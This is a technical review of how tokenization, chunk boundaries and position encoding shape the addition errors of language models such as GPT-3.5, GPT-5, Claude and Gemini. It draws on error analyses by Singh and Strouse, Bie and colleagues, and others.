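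Irregular splits are unlikely to explain the addition result. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer, which encodes every number up to 361 as a single token when it follows a space. No answer in this test exceeded 149, so all operands and answers were single tokens, yet the gap remained. Splits are harder to rule out for multiplication, because products ran to 4950 and the tokenizer splits most numbers of that size. Frequent numbers also tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 2 or 10 is easy for any procedure. The gap was very small when the model converted decades to years, which only requires appending a 0.

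Familiarity with particular sums cannot be the whole explanation either. Nogueira and colleagues gave 1,000 examples of 15-digit addition in base 19 to T5, which had very probably seen little of that number system in training. The model reached 97.6% accuracy, compared with 99.3% in base 10.

Singh and Strouse checked whether token frequency could explain the errors they found in GPT-3.5. OpenAI does not release that model's training data, so they estimated frequency from merge rank, the order in which BPE created the tokens. Tokens created earlier are generally more frequent. For each wrong token in an answer, they checked whether it was more frequent than the correct one by this measure.

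When numbers were grouped from the right, the wrong token was more frequent than the correct one in 15 of 25 errors (60%). When they were grouped from the left, it was more frequent in 238 of 425 (56%). Chance would give 50%. Singh and Strouse report p-values of 0.115 and 0.005, but the first seems to be the probability of more than 15 out of 25. The probability of 15 or more is about 0.21, so the smaller sample is very weak evidence of a preference for frequent tokens. The larger sample shows a real but slight preference.

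They also looked at errors in which the model's token was off by one, and ranked the correct token and its two neighbours by frequency. The model chose the most frequent of the three in 7 of 24 cases with grouping from the right and in 17 of 53 with grouping from the left, close to the one in three expected by chance. On problems where the answer was longer than both operands, the wrong token was the most frequent of ten candidates about 16% of the time, against 10% by chance. Singh and Strouse conclude that frequency was not the main cause, and suggest that GPT-3.5 may have differed from GPT-J because it is presumably larger.

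This does not contradict the GPT-J result, because Razeghi and colleagues measured how common the numbers in the question were, while Singh and Strouse measured how common the wrong answer's tokens were. A model could be worse with rare operands without favouring common tokens when it fails. Merge rank is also an imperfect measure of how common a token is, as Singh and Strouse acknowledge. It reflects the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model.

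### Why the two explanations are hard to separate under BPE

GPT-3.5 has a token for every number of up to three digits, so frequency doesn't affect how it splits them. Under pure BPE, a string that is common in the tokenizer's corpus gets its own token, and it is probably common in the model's training text too. The model therefore processes a common number as one token, updates its embedding more often and trains on more sums that contain it. If such a model adds 710 more accurately than 711, any of these could be the reason. A plot of accuracy against frequency wouldn't distinguish them, because it would slope upwards in every case.

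Razeghi and colleagues' addition test happens to avoid this problem because all its numbers are single tokens, while their frequencies differ. The opposite comparison would keep frequency nearly constant and vary the split. One way is to compare numbers just common enough to get their own token with numbers not quite common enough. Another is to give GPT-2 or GPT-J the same sum with and without spaces. The number 485 is equally common either way, but it is one token in one version and two in the other. Removing the spaces also changes the prompt slightly, so the experimenter would need to check that this has no effect on sums whose splits stay the same.

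### Irregular splits in 2025 and 2026

Developers have largely abandoned pure BPE for numbers. Claude 2.1 (2023) was among the later models to use it. Singh and Strouse found that Claude's vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens covered more three-digit strings than GPT-3's 50,000 but still had gaps. By contrast, Bie and colleagues (2026) found that every model whose number splitting they could determine follows a regular scheme.

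The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) still lists BPE tokenization as a root cause of number errors, but also notes that Llama 3 no longer uses it for numerals. Whether the explanation applies therefore depends on the model. BPE tokenization cannot explain a wrong whole-number sum from Llama 3 or GPT-5. It also cannot explain the survey's example of a model claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 when the model splits these numbers regularly, as 9|.|11 and 9|.|9.

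Developers choose a model's vocabulary before training, and Ni points out that tokenizer-level changes often cannot be applied afterwards. GPT-2, GPT-J and the first OLMo will therefore keep splitting numbers irregularly, so an error analysis of these models has to record how the tokenizer split each operand.

Current models can also split numbers inconsistently in their output. A vocabulary with all strings of up to three digits allows 830 as a single token, but also as 83|0, 8|30 or 8|3|0. The tokenizer always uses the single token for input, but the model can generate any of these splits in its answer. Ayoobi and colleagues observed open models splitting words in nonstandard ways, though they did not test sums. Models with only single-digit tokens can write 830 in only one way. For models with longer tokens, researchers should record the tokens the model produced if they want to know where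 in a token an error falls, because running the finished answer through the tokenizer could give a different split.

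## Left-to-right chunks and the wrong fourth digit

GPT-3.5 always groups digits in threes from the left, so its mistakes don't come from irregular splits like GPT-3's. When a sum was longer than both operands, the March 2023 version nearly always got the fourth digit wrong. Singh and Strouse examined both the wrong digits and the probabilities the model had given those digits. OpenAI has long since replaced that model, and newer ones add far better, but its errors are a good test of what can be inferred from an error pattern because they follow the token boundaries so closely.

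### The 1,300 sums

Singh and Strouse began with 90 sums, ten for each pairing of seven-, eight- and nine-digit operands. Numbers of these lengths always take three tokens. The model seemed to fail more often when the answer had more digits than either operand, as in 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. To test this, they generated a larger set of new sums, this time also controlling the length of the answer. With operands and answers all between seven and nine digits long, there are 13 possible combinations of lengths, and they drew 100 random sums for each. Before each sum, the prompt showed eight solved examples with the same operand and answer lengths.

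The model answered every sum twice, once written plainly and once with commas, which force the tokenizer to group digits from the right. With commas, it got 1,275 of the 1,300 sums right. Without commas, its accuracy depended on the length of the answer. It got 844 of 900 sums right (94%) in the nine combinations where the answer is as long as the longer operand (a length match), but only 33 of 400 (8.25%) in the four where the answer is longer than both operands (a length mismatch).

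Of the 367 failures in the mismatch group, two were invalid answers or had the wrong length. The other 365 all had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, and some also had a wrong fifth, sixth or seventh digit.

Every length-mismatch sum has a carry out of its leading column, but the difficulty of that carry is unlikely to explain the errors, because the same sums have the same carry when written with commas. The model made 25 errors in total with commas, so it got at least 94% of the length-mismatch sums right in that format. It also did not have to work out the length of the answer, because the eight examples showed it.

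The length mismatch also accounts for most of the errors in the first test. If the operands of each length were chosen uniformly at random, about 21 of the 90 sums would have had an answer longer than both operands. GPT-3.5 missed 22 (75.6% accuracy). Its score on such a test therefore depends heavily on how many answers gain a digit, and fixing only the operands' lengths leaves that number to chance.

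### One sum, chunk by chunk

GPT-3.5's tokenizer splits 8302080 and 3529456 into 830|208|0 and 352|945|6, and their sum into 118|315|36. Adding the matching chunks gives the right digits, but they are split in different places from the answer's tokens.

| Chunks | Sum | Where the digits go |
|---|---|---|
| 830 + 352 | 1182 | 118 is the first token, and 2 is left over |
| 208 + 945 | 1153 | 1 carries into the leftover 2, 15 completes the second token, and 3 is left over |
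| 0 + 6 | 6 | the leftover 3 and the 6 form the third token, 36 |

The second token is 315. Its first digit, 3, is the 2 left over from the first pair of chunks plus the 1 carried from the second pair, so it depends on both pairs.

Changing a single digit removes this complication. The sum 4302080 + 3529456 = 7831536 is tokenized as 430|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 783|153|6. The first answer token is 430 + 352 plus a carry, the second is the last three digits of 208 + 945, and the third is 0 + 6. Each answer token depends on one pair of chunks and at most a carry from the next pair. Both answers end in 831536, but the extra digit at the front of 11831536 shifts every later digit by one place, so the token boundaries fall between different digits.

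When the digits are grouped from the right, the extra digit has no such effect. The operands are 8|302|080 and 3|529|456, and the answer is 11|831|536. The answer's last token is 080 + 456, its middle token is 302 + 529, and its first is 8 + 3. The final carry makes the first token longer and does not change the others. Buckley describes grouping from the right as keeping the token boundary from moving when there is a carry.

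Hugging Face's blog post *From Digits to Decisions* uses a shorter example, 3789 + 8791 = 12580. Grouping digits from the left splits the operands into 378|9 and 879|1 and the answer into 125|80. The last digits, 9 and 1, add up to 10, but the 0 shares a token with an 8 that comes mostly from the operands' first chunks, 378 and 879.

A model that writes single digits could predict the 3, 1 and 5 of 315 separately, but GPT-3.5 has to predict all three at once. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) argue in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* that the output token determines what a model must resolve in a single run. Singh and Strouse suggest that the model found the 15 and guessed the digit in front of it, choosing from 015, 115, 215 and so on up to 915.

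### A fixed place and a nearly random value

The probabilities the model assigned to its tokens support this suggestion. At each step, OpenAI's service returned the five most probable tokens and their probabilities. Singh and Strouse used these probabilities to estimate the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across tokens. Entropy, measured in nats, is the sum of −p ln p over all the tokens in the vocabulary, where p is a token's probability. It is 0 if the model is certain of one token and ln 10, or 2.30 nats, if the model considers ten tokens equally likely.

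Five probabilities are not enough for an exact figure, but they are enough for a lower bound. No token outside the top five can be more probable than the fifth, which has probability p₅. Each of the missing tokens therefore contributes at least −ln p₅ for every unit of probability it holds, so that

H ≥ −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₅ ln p₅) − (1 − p₁ − … − p₅) ln p₅.

On the length-mismatch sums, this bound averaged 2.066 nats when the model's answer was wrong and 2.061 when it was right. An even choice among eight tokens has an entropy of 2.08 nats, so the model's uncertainty was about that high or higher in both cases. The similar averages suggest that the correct answers were lucky guesses. Their number is also consistent with guessing, since a random fourth digit would be right in about 40 of 400 sums, slightly more than the 33 observed.

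On length-match sums, by contrast, the entropy of correct answers was about 0.03, close to certainty. The few wrong answers had an entropy of about 0.45 because probability was split mostly between two tokens, and the correct token nearly always ranked second.

There are slight signs that the model's guess at the fourth digit was not completely random. In 49.6% of the wrong answers, the correct token was among the model's top five, compared with 44% expected by chance. The chance rate is below half because the model always wrote its top choice, which was wrong in these cases, so the correct token had to be in one of the other nine places, four of which are in the top five. Singh and Strouse instead use a chance rate of 50%, which comes from random guessing among all ten tokens.

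Singh and Strouse also found that the wrong digit was slightly more likely to be one away from the correct digit than further off, and they read this as a possible bias towards the correct value. Random guessing would produce a similar preference, because 18 of the 90 ordered pairs of different digits differ by one and only two differ by nine. The preference is therefore weak evidence that the model had partly computed the digit.

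The entropy also rules out a lost carry as the only error. A model that had computed the leftover 2 but not whether a 1 would carry into it would split its probability between 2 and 3. Its errors would always be off by one, and its entropy would be at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. GPT-3.5's entropy was about three times that, so it seems to have lacked the column's own digit as well as the carry.

The errors in the fourth digit are odd because the token before it depends on the same column of digits. In 830 + 352, the last digits are 0 and 2, so nothing carries and the first token is 118. In 838 + 354, they are 8 and 4, which add up to 12, so the total is 1192 and the first token is 119. The last digits add up to 10 or more in 45 of the 100 possible pairs. In about one sum in twenty, they add up to 9 and a carry from the second pair of chunks changes the first token. GPT-3.5 wrote the first token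 correctly in practically every sum, so it must have used the last digits to predict it. For the next token it needed the units digit of their sum, but it wrote something close to a random digit.

### Operands of unequal length

Singh and Strouse suspected that misalignment between the input and output chunks caused the failure. Ayoobi and colleagues similarly describe the problem as fragments that obscure the digits' place value. But if misaligned chunks were enough to cause the failure, the model should also have failed when the two operands had different lengths.

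Left-to-right chunks of an eight-digit and a seven-digit number never cover exactly the same decimal places. The first chunk of 45302080 is 453, which starts at the ten millions, and the first chunk of 3529456 is 352, which starts at the millions. The operands' chunks are misaligned like this in six of the nine length-match combinations.

| Operand lengths | Answer length | The answer's chunks line up with | Sums | Wrong |
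|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7+7, 8+8, 9+9 | 7, 8, 9 | both operands | 300 | 56 in this row and the next together |
| 8+7, 9+7, 9+8, in either order | 8, 9, 9 | the longer operand only | 600 | 56 in this row and the previous one together |
| 7+7, 8+8, 8+7 in either order | 8, 9, 9 | neither operand | 400 | 367 |

Even if all 56 errors had come from the 600 sums with operands of unequal length, the model would have failed on 9% of them, compared with 92% of the length-mismatch sums. It could evidently handle operands whose chunks were misaligned with each other, but not answers whose chunks were misaligned with those of both operands.

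The sum 45302080 + 3529456 = 48831536 shows how much regrouping the model managed in the middle row of the table. The operands are tokenized as 453|020|80 and 352|945|6, and the answer as 488|315|36. The second answer token is again 315, which the model has to get by adding 020 from the longer operand to 294 from the shorter one, plus a carry. But 294 is split across two tokens, with its 2 at the end of 352 and its 94 at the start of 945. A model that could not combine digits from neighbouring tokens would fail on sums like this, and GPT-3.5 got most of them right.

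In both 45302080 + 3529456 and 8302080 + 3529456, the fourth digit of the answer is 0 + 2 plus a carry of 1. In the first sum, the 0 is in the second chunk of its operand and the 2 is in the first chunk of the other. In the second sum, both are in first chunks. In all 13 combinations, the two digits are both in first chunks when the answer is longer than both operands, and otherwise at least one is in a second chunk. GPT-3.5 could add the two digits when one of them was a token earlier than the answer's fourth digit, but apparently not when both were.

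One possible explanation is that the model writes the second answer token by starting from the second chunk of the longer operand and adding whatever digits of the shorter one belong to the same places. This would work in all nine length-match combinations and in none of the other four. This is a conjecture, and the seventh digit counts against it. In a length-mismatch sum, the seventh digit has the same difficulty as the fourth, one token later. In the worked example, the third token is 36, and its 3 is left over from the second pair of chunks. If the model could not use leftover digits, the seventh digit should be wrong nearly as often as the fourth, but Singh and Strouse found it wrong only sometimes.

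The errors may depend on the last chunks of the operands, which have only one or two digits in these sums, making it easier to tell whether they produce a carry. The model may also have had a separate way of finding the last digits of an answer. Neither possibility follows from the errors, and a misalignment account that treats every shifted token alike does not predict the errors.

### A flawed algorithm or a missing conversion

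Singh and Strouse describe the processing as systematic but flawed. They read the errors as a sign of an underlying algorithm rather than of loose matching to similar sums.

Much of this is convincing. There are about 80 trillion pairs of seven-digit numbers, so the model can have seen only a tiny fraction of these sums. A model that relied on loose resemblance to sums it had seen might get the size of an answer roughly right and the later digits increasingly wrong. GPT-3.5 instead wrote three correct digits, one wrong digit and then usually correct digits to the end, so it must have computed most of each answer. But the evidence for this is the correct digits, since the wrong ones show only where the computation failed.

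The alternative is that GPT-3.5 could add but couldn't regroup the digits from the operands' token boundaries to the answer's. The chunk sums 1182, 1153 and 6 contain all the information in the answer, but they follow the operands' boundaries. To write 118|315|36, the model has to split the digits in different places. If it has no reliable way to pass the 2 left over from 1182 to the next token, it has nothing to put in front of the 15.

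Some evidence suggests that converting between digit groupings is a separate task from addition. When prompted to rewrite the problem with commas before answering, GPT-3.5 added nearly as well as when the problem already had commas. Singh and Strouse conclude that models can convert between groupings but do not do so implicitly while answering. The calculator module in *IGC* needs an extra step for a similar conversion, to find where a number ends and shift its digits to the right magnitude. *IGC* describes the number's length as non-local information, which is much harder to learn because it cannot be read from the chunk alone.

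Sums with operands of unequal length complicate this account too. Adding 45302080 and 3529456 requires regrouping the digits of the shorter operand to match the longer one, which the model could do. It also placed the 15 correctly most of the time, even though 208 + 945 ends in 153 and the 15 has to move one place along. The model failed specifically at bringing forward a digit whose two source digits were both in the previous pair of chunks, rather than at regrouping in general.

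The two readings are partly compatible, since a procedure that adds chunks and omits the step for leftovers is an algorithm with a missing conversion. They differ over what the wrong digit means. A bug in Brown and VanLehn's sense would determine which wrong digit appears. A rule that dropped the leftover 2 but kept the carry would always write 115, and one that kept the leftover but dropped the carry would always write 215. GPT-3.5 spread its probability over most of the ten digits, so neither rule describes it. The error pattern therefore shows where a piece of information is missing, but gives almost no evidence about the rule the model uses when it has that information.

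An observer who didn't know about the tokens would also misidentify where the error occurs. Teachers count columns from the units, so the fourth digit from the left is the ten thousands in an eight-digit answer and the hundred thousands in a nine-digit answer. GPT-3.5's weak column therefore seems to move when the numbers get longer, although the error is always in the first digit of the second token.

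### The same failure in other models

Singh and Strouse repeated the answer-length test on later OpenAI models. Two newer versions of GPT-3.5 lost about as much accuracy on length-mismatch sums as the March 2023 version. GPT-4 lost less than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo did. Singh and Strouse attribute this to scale, assuming that GPT-4 is larger than the other two and had more training data. OpenAI has not published the models' sizes, so their explanation is a guess.

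Buckley's July 2024 test did not sort the sums by answer length, but its results fit the same failure. He gave each model 300 sums of random numbers between 1,000,000 and 999,999,999. If he drew the numbers uniformly, nine in ten had nine digits and about half of the answers had ten. GPT-3.5 got 50.3% right, close to the 51% expected from the accuracies that Singh and Strouse measured, which were 8.25% with a length mismatch and 94% without one. Their 1,300 sums included no ten-digit answers, so the agreement suggests that the failure extends to answers that need a fourth token.

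In the same test, Llama 3 70B got 68% of the sums right and GPT-4o got 94%. GPT-4o made only about 18 errors in 300 sums, so if about 150 of the sums had a longer answer, it got at least 88% of those right. A model with left-to-right chunks can therefore learn whatever GPT-3.5 lacked.

A smaller Llama shows a less regular effect. Hugging Face tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on addition problems with the digits grouped from the left, as in its training, and then from the right. It separated sums with a final carry from those without one. The post defines a final carry as one that adds a token to the answer, but this can only happen when the operands' length is a multiple of three, so it presumably means an extra digit. On sums with a final carry, the gap between the two groupings followed a pattern that repeated every three digits of operand length. Grouping from the left was slightly better when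 the length was a multiple of three. Grouping from the right was better at the next length, and its lead was larger at the one after that.

Misalignment alone would not predict this. In 999999 + 111111 = 1111110, grouping from the left splits the operands into 999|999 and 111|111 and the answer into 111|111|0. The answer's tokens don't line up with those of either operand, so grouping from the left should do badly. But grouping from the right also has a problem at these lengths. The answer becomes 1|111|110, one token longer than either operand, so its second token corresponds to their first. The post describes right-to-left accuracy as shooting up at the next length, which suggests that it was low at the multiple of three. The cycle may therefore show that accuracy is low under both groupings when the answer gains a token, and slightly higher when grouping from the left because the model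 trained on that grouping.

Operand length still affects accuracy in newer models. In 2026, Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5, which also groups digits from the left, added two numbers of equal length more accurately when that length was a multiple of three digits.

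## Chunk length and answers with shifted columns

The link between GPT-5's accuracy and multiples of three appeared in sums much longer than those Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5. Bie and colleagues had six language models add numbers of up to 100 digits and sorted the wrong answers by type. Many of the wrong answers matched the sum of the two numbers with one shifted sideways, as when a pupil misaligns the columns. The size of the shift depended on how many digits the model's tokens hold.

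### Ten thousand sums for each model

For every length from 1 to 100 digits, Bie and colleagues drew 100 pairs of random numbers of that length. They asked Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B for each sum and told the models to write just the answer. They ignored commas and counted a reply as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it.

Every model became less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already got a noticeable share of the sums wrong at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short Python script to do the addition. But it sometimes skipped the script or copied the result incorrectly.

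More than half of each model's wrong answers were misalignments or close-carry errors. In a misalignment, the digits of one number are shifted relative to the other's. In a close-carry error, the model makes a carrying mistake where a column sums to 9 or 10.

| Model | Digits per token | Errors that fit either type | Usual shift of the second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to three | 87.9% | three places right |
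| GPT-4o | up to three | 77.5% | three places right |
| GPT-5 | up to three | 62.9% | left or right |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | one | 92.4% | one place right |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | one | 60.4% | one place right |
| Gemma 3 27B | one | 55.6% | one place right |

Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. The two types rarely overlapped. Across all models, 8,081 answers fit only misalignment, 9,347 fit only a close carry, and 543 fit both.

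### How the test detects a shift

The correct sum of 402315386 and 351264108 is 753579494. If the second number slides one place to the right, the model in effect adds 4023153860 and 351264108 and gets 4374417968. If it slides three places, the model adds 402315386000 and 351264108 and gets 402666650108.

For two numbers A and B, Bie and colleagues computed every such sum for shifts of one to ten places in either direction:

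A × 10^s + B and A + B × 10^s, for s = 1, 2, …, 10.

They counted a wrong answer as a misalignment if its first six digits matched those of any of these 20 sums. In the example, any answer beginning 437441 or 402666 would count. They did not require a longer match because a model that has misaligned the numbers tends to make further mistakes in later digits. A random string of digits would pass the test about 0.002% of the time.

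Wrong answers are not random strings, though, and the test is weaker for large shifts. With a shift of three places, the first three digits of the shifted sum are copied from A and the next three come from addition. With a shift of six or more, all six are copied from A, apart from a possible carry. A model that began by copying the first number and then made mistakes would therefore be counted as having misaligned the columns by a large shift. Bie and colleagues excluded only answers identical to one of the two numbers. The usual shifts of one and three places are more reliable evidence, because at least three of the six digits must come from addition.

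The test also misses some shifts. If a model adds the first twenty digits correctly and then misaligns the columns, its answer begins with six correct digits, so the test does not count it as a shift. Some of the 37% of GPT-5's errors that fit neither type may be late shifts.

A shifted answer is wrong in almost every digit, so comparing it with the correct answer digit by digit would not have revealed the pattern. Bie and colleagues measured how far wrong answers were from correct ones using edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. On sums of 40 to 80 digits, most models' errors formed two clusters. Those close to the correct answer were mostly close carries, and those far from it were mostly misalignments. Without the shifted sums for comparison, the second cluster would look like guessing.

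### One token to the right

The shifts of one and three places are both shifts of one token. If a model adds each token of the second number to the token one position too far right in the first, the digits are misaligned by one place with one-digit tokens and by three places with three-digit tokens.

| Tokens | First number | Second number | Answer after a slip of one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| single digits | 4\|0\|2\|3\|1\|5\|3\|8\|6 | 3\|5\|1\|2\|6\|4\|1\|0\|8 | 4374417968 |
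| groups of three | 402\|315\|386 | 351\|264\|108 | 402666650108 |

With three-digit chunks, the model copies 402, adds 315 and 351 to get 666, adds 386 and 264 to get 650, and copies 108. With single digits, the same one-chunk misalignment shifts the number by one place.

GPT-4o and Gemini may be following the same procedure on different tokens, but an observer who knew nothing about tokens would probably explain their shifts separately. Gemini's shift of one place looks like a misaligned column. GPT-4o's shift of three places changes a number's size by a factor of a thousand, so the observer might suspect that GPT-4o confuses thousands with millions, or that it learned to group digits from numbers with commas. The observer might then conclude that Gemini adds in columns and that GPT-4o adds in groups of three, the way people read large numbers aloud.

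The evidence for this comes from only six models, which differ in more than their tokenizers. All three single-digit models are Google's, while the models with longer tokens come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Something else in Google's training could have produced the one-place shift. Testing a single-digit model from another company would help check this.

The three-place shift also can't show whether Claude groups digits from the left or from the right, because both groupings can produce the same wrong answer. For 8302080 + 3529456, shifting the second number three places to the right gives 8305609456. If the chunks run from the left, a slip of one token adds 352 to 208 and gives 830|560|945|6. If they run from the right, the slip adds 3 to 302 and gives 8|305|609|456.

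In every model except GPT-5, the number that moved right was nearly always the second. Bie and colleagues suggest that people usually write the longer number first, so a model may tend to treat the first number as longer even when the two are equally long.

### GPT-5 and multiples of three

GPT-5's accuracy rose and fell with a period of three digits, particularly on longer numbers. Bie and colleagues plotted separate accuracy curves for lengths that were multiples of three, one above a multiple, and two above. The curve for multiples of three was clearly higher than the other two. GPT-5 reads a 99-digit number as 33 three-digit tokens, whereas a 100-digit number has an additional token with a single digit. The model seems to make more mistakes when a number includes such a short token.

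To look for the same three-digit cycle in other models, Bie and colleagues computed the discrete Fourier transform of each model's misalignment rate across lengths. The transform breaks a curve into regular cycles and measures the strength of each. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 all had a peak at a frequency of 1/3, which corresponds to a cycle that repeats every three digits, and the three single-digit models had no peak there. Bie and colleagues scaled each model's spectrum to the same overall size, so a peak's height measures how much of the variation follows the cycle, not how many errors the model made.

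Smoothing the plotted results can hide this cycle. Bie and colleagues' main accuracy chart includes a moving average over ten neighbouring lengths. Any ten consecutive lengths contain three or four multiples of three, so the average nearly cancels the cycle out. Testing only lengths that are multiples of ten would distort the cycle. Of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90, only 30, 60 and 90 are multiples of three, so GPT-5 would seem to recover every thirty digits instead of every three.

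The length-mismatch effect in GPT-3.5 would not produce this cycle by itself, because the share of sums whose answers are longer than the operands is practically the same at every length from two digits up. Dividing two random d-digit numbers by 10^d puts each between 0.1 and 1, so all such pairs fill a square with an area of 0.81. The pairs that sum to less than 1, whose answers have no extra digit, fill a triangle with an area of 0.32. The answer is therefore longer in 1 − 0.32/0.81, or about 60%, of the sums. If all these sums were equally hard, they would lower accuracy equally at every length. To produce the cycle, their difficulty would have to vary with length, as the results for Llama 3 8B suggest it might.

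Short tokens at the end of the answer don't explain the cycle well either.

| Operand length | Last token of each operand | Answers made up only of full tokens |
|---|---|---|
| multiple of three | three digits | about 40% |
| one above a multiple | one digit | none |
| two above a multiple | two digits | about 60% |

GPT-5 did best when the operand length was a multiple of three, even though most answers at those lengths end in a one-digit token. If its difficulty were in writing a short last token, it should have done best at lengths two above a multiple of three, where the answer's extra digit often completes the last group of three. The result suggests that short tokens in the operands matter more, assuming that GPT-5 writes its answers without commas, in groups of three digits from the left.

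It is not obvious why those tokens should matter. They come at the end of each number, but the test for misalignment uses the first six digits of the answer, which in a 100-digit sum depend on tokens some thirty positions earlier. Perhaps the model aligns the numbers by their ends or overall lengths, and a short token disturbs this. Bie and colleagues say only that tokens with varying numbers of digits may make misalignment worse.

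### Uneven accuracy as evidence of memorization

A researcher who analyzes arithmetic digit by digit may take uneven accuracy across number lengths as evidence that the model has no rule for addition. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) draw this conclusion in *Do PhD-level LLMs Truly Grasp Elementary Addition?* from tests of several model families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In several models, accuracy fell for numbers of four to six digits and recovered at eight to ten.

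Yan and colleagues argue that a system that follows a rule should either be equally accurate at every length, like a perfect calculator, or make more mistakes as the numbers grow, like a person. The models' accuracy curves matched neither pattern, so the researchers concluded that the models rely on "a patchwork of length-specific heuristics and memorized patterns."

Yan and colleagues' argument wrongly assumes that a longer number is always harder for the model, as GPT-5's cycle shows. Suppose a model applies one rule to chunks of three digits and is less reliable when a number ends in a short chunk. It will do better on 12-digit numbers than on 10-digit ones, even though both take four tokens. Its accuracy will rise and fall as numbers get longer, even though it doesn't use different rules for different lengths.

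Three-digit chunks do not explain the paper's curve, however. They would make six-digit sums relatively easy, but six digits falls within the dip. Qwen2.5-7B, the only model with figures reported at each length, also uses single-digit tokens. Its accuracy fell from 99% at one digit to 79% at nine, stayed close to 79% up to 13 digits, and then fell to 51.5% at 19 before rising to 57.7% at 20. Accuracy did not recover at eight to ten digits. Memorization may partly explain the results for some of these models, but an uneven curve is weak evidence for it.

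### More misalignment with single-digit tokens

Bie and colleagues point out that the models with single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors overall. Chunking therefore cannot be the cause of these errors. They suggest that longer tokens might even reduce them, and that mixing token lengths cancels part of this benefit.

This would make sense if the difficulty were finding the matching token. In a sum of two 99-digit numbers, a model with single-digit tokens has to pick the right one of 99 tokens in each number, and a model with three-digit chunks one of 33. But the comparison has the same weakness as before, because all the single-digit models are Google's.

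Small models with single-digit tokens can fail on long sums even after further training on shorter ones. *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on sums of two equally long numbers. The model got at most 2% right at every length from 17 digits on. After light fine-tuning on 25,600 sums of up to 12 digits, it got 91.5% right at those lengths, 13.0% at 13 to 20 digits and none at 21 to 30.

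### Position encoding as a rival cause

The models in these studies are transformers, which process the tokens of a text in parallel. For the order of the tokens, they depend on a position encoding, which is extra information attached to the tokens or used when the model compares them. To add two numbers, a transformer has to use this information to find the digits in the same column.

The distance between matching digits of the two addends grows with the length of the numbers. In a sum of two nine-digit numbers with single-digit tokens, matching digits are ten tokens apart, counting the plus sign as one token. With 50-digit numbers they are 51 apart. A model that is off by one token adds digits from different columns.

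McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, proposed that this step is harder for transformers than the addition itself. They trained small models from scratch on 20 million sums of numbers with up to 20 digits, written with the units digit first. Some of the models had Abacus embeddings, which give each digit a learned marker for its place within its number. Because the numbers start with the units, all units digits share one marker and all tens digits another. The model can then match columns by their markers without counting tokens.

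A model trained on 20-digit numbers would normally never see the markers for later places. McLeish and colleagues therefore started the numbering at a random point between 1 and 100 during training, with the same starting point for every number in a batch. In tests the numbering always started at 1.

With these markers, a standard transformer got 92.9% of sums right when the numbers were longer than those in training, up to 100 digits. A version that reused its layers and fed the input into each one again reached 99.1%. The comparison models, which used other position encodings, also received numbers units first but did much worse on longer sums, so the reversed order alone does not explain the gain. The new models handled numbers six times as long as those in training, compared with about 2.5 times for earlier methods.

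In the same month, *Position Coupling* (2024) reported a similar result with a different method, which gives matching digits of the operands and the answer the same position number. With this method, transformers trained on sums of up to 30 digits added 200-digit numbers almost perfectly. A follow-up, *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024), extends the approach to multiplication and to sums of more than two numbers.

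These experiments are good evidence that small transformers fail at long addition largely because they lose track of the columns. They are weaker evidence about GPT-5 or Gemini, which were trained on ordinary text, where numbers are written with the most significant digit first. Ni notes that Abacus embeddings, like tokenizer changes, often can't be added after training. Repeating the experiment on an existing commercial model would therefore be difficult even for its developer.

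Another of Rivadeneira Quintero's experiments is closer to such a test, though on small models. He had an AI agent write new components directly into two Qwen2.5 models without training. The agent could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits, and its instructions covered how to read the operands using the models' existing position codes. All ten modified models answered 3,000 test sums of up to 30 digits without a mistake. The original tokens and position codes evidently contained enough information for exact addition. But the new components also handled the carries, so the result does not show how many of the original errors came from misalignment.

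Poor position tracking and tokenization can both contribute to the same error. Poor tracking would explain why a model picks the wrong token, and the token's length would determine whether the answer is off by one place or three. An error analysis can measure the size of this shift, but the size is weak evidence of why the model lost track of position.

### Scores for newer models

Ni tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on Number Cookbook, a set of basic tasks with whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. One group of tests used numbers of ordinary length and the other used longer numbers.

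| Model | Exact answers, ordinary lengths | Exact answers, longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, extended reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

Length was still a problem for the newer models, but Gemini 3 lost little accuracy when it could reason extensively before answering, which took about 21 times as many tokens per question. Ni suggests that written reasoning gives a model room to line up columns and track carries, which it would otherwise have to do internally. Bie and colleagues do not state GPT-5's reasoning setting, so its cycle of three may be weaker or stronger at other settings.

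Ni's scores combine addition with many other tasks and are not broken down by type of error. They show that these models fail more often on longer numbers, but not whether the columns in their wrong answers still shift by one token.

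## Carry errors: chunk boundaries or a short lookahead

Wrong carries are the usual evidence that a language model adds in columns, and OpenAI's researchers interpreted GPT-3's missed carries this way. Models with single-digit tokens and models with three-digit tokens both make carry errors, so the tokenizer cannot be the only cause, though it can affect which carries fail. A rival explanation is that a model writing the higher digits first uses too few of the lower ones to work out the carry.

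### Errors in the last digit of a chunk

If GPT-3.5 added in columns and sometimes lost a carry, it should have failed more often on sums with more carries. Singh and Strouse found no such trend in their 1,300 sums, with or without commas. For the format without commas, they excluded length-mismatch sums, which the model nearly always got wrong. They included only carry counts shared by at least 50 sums.

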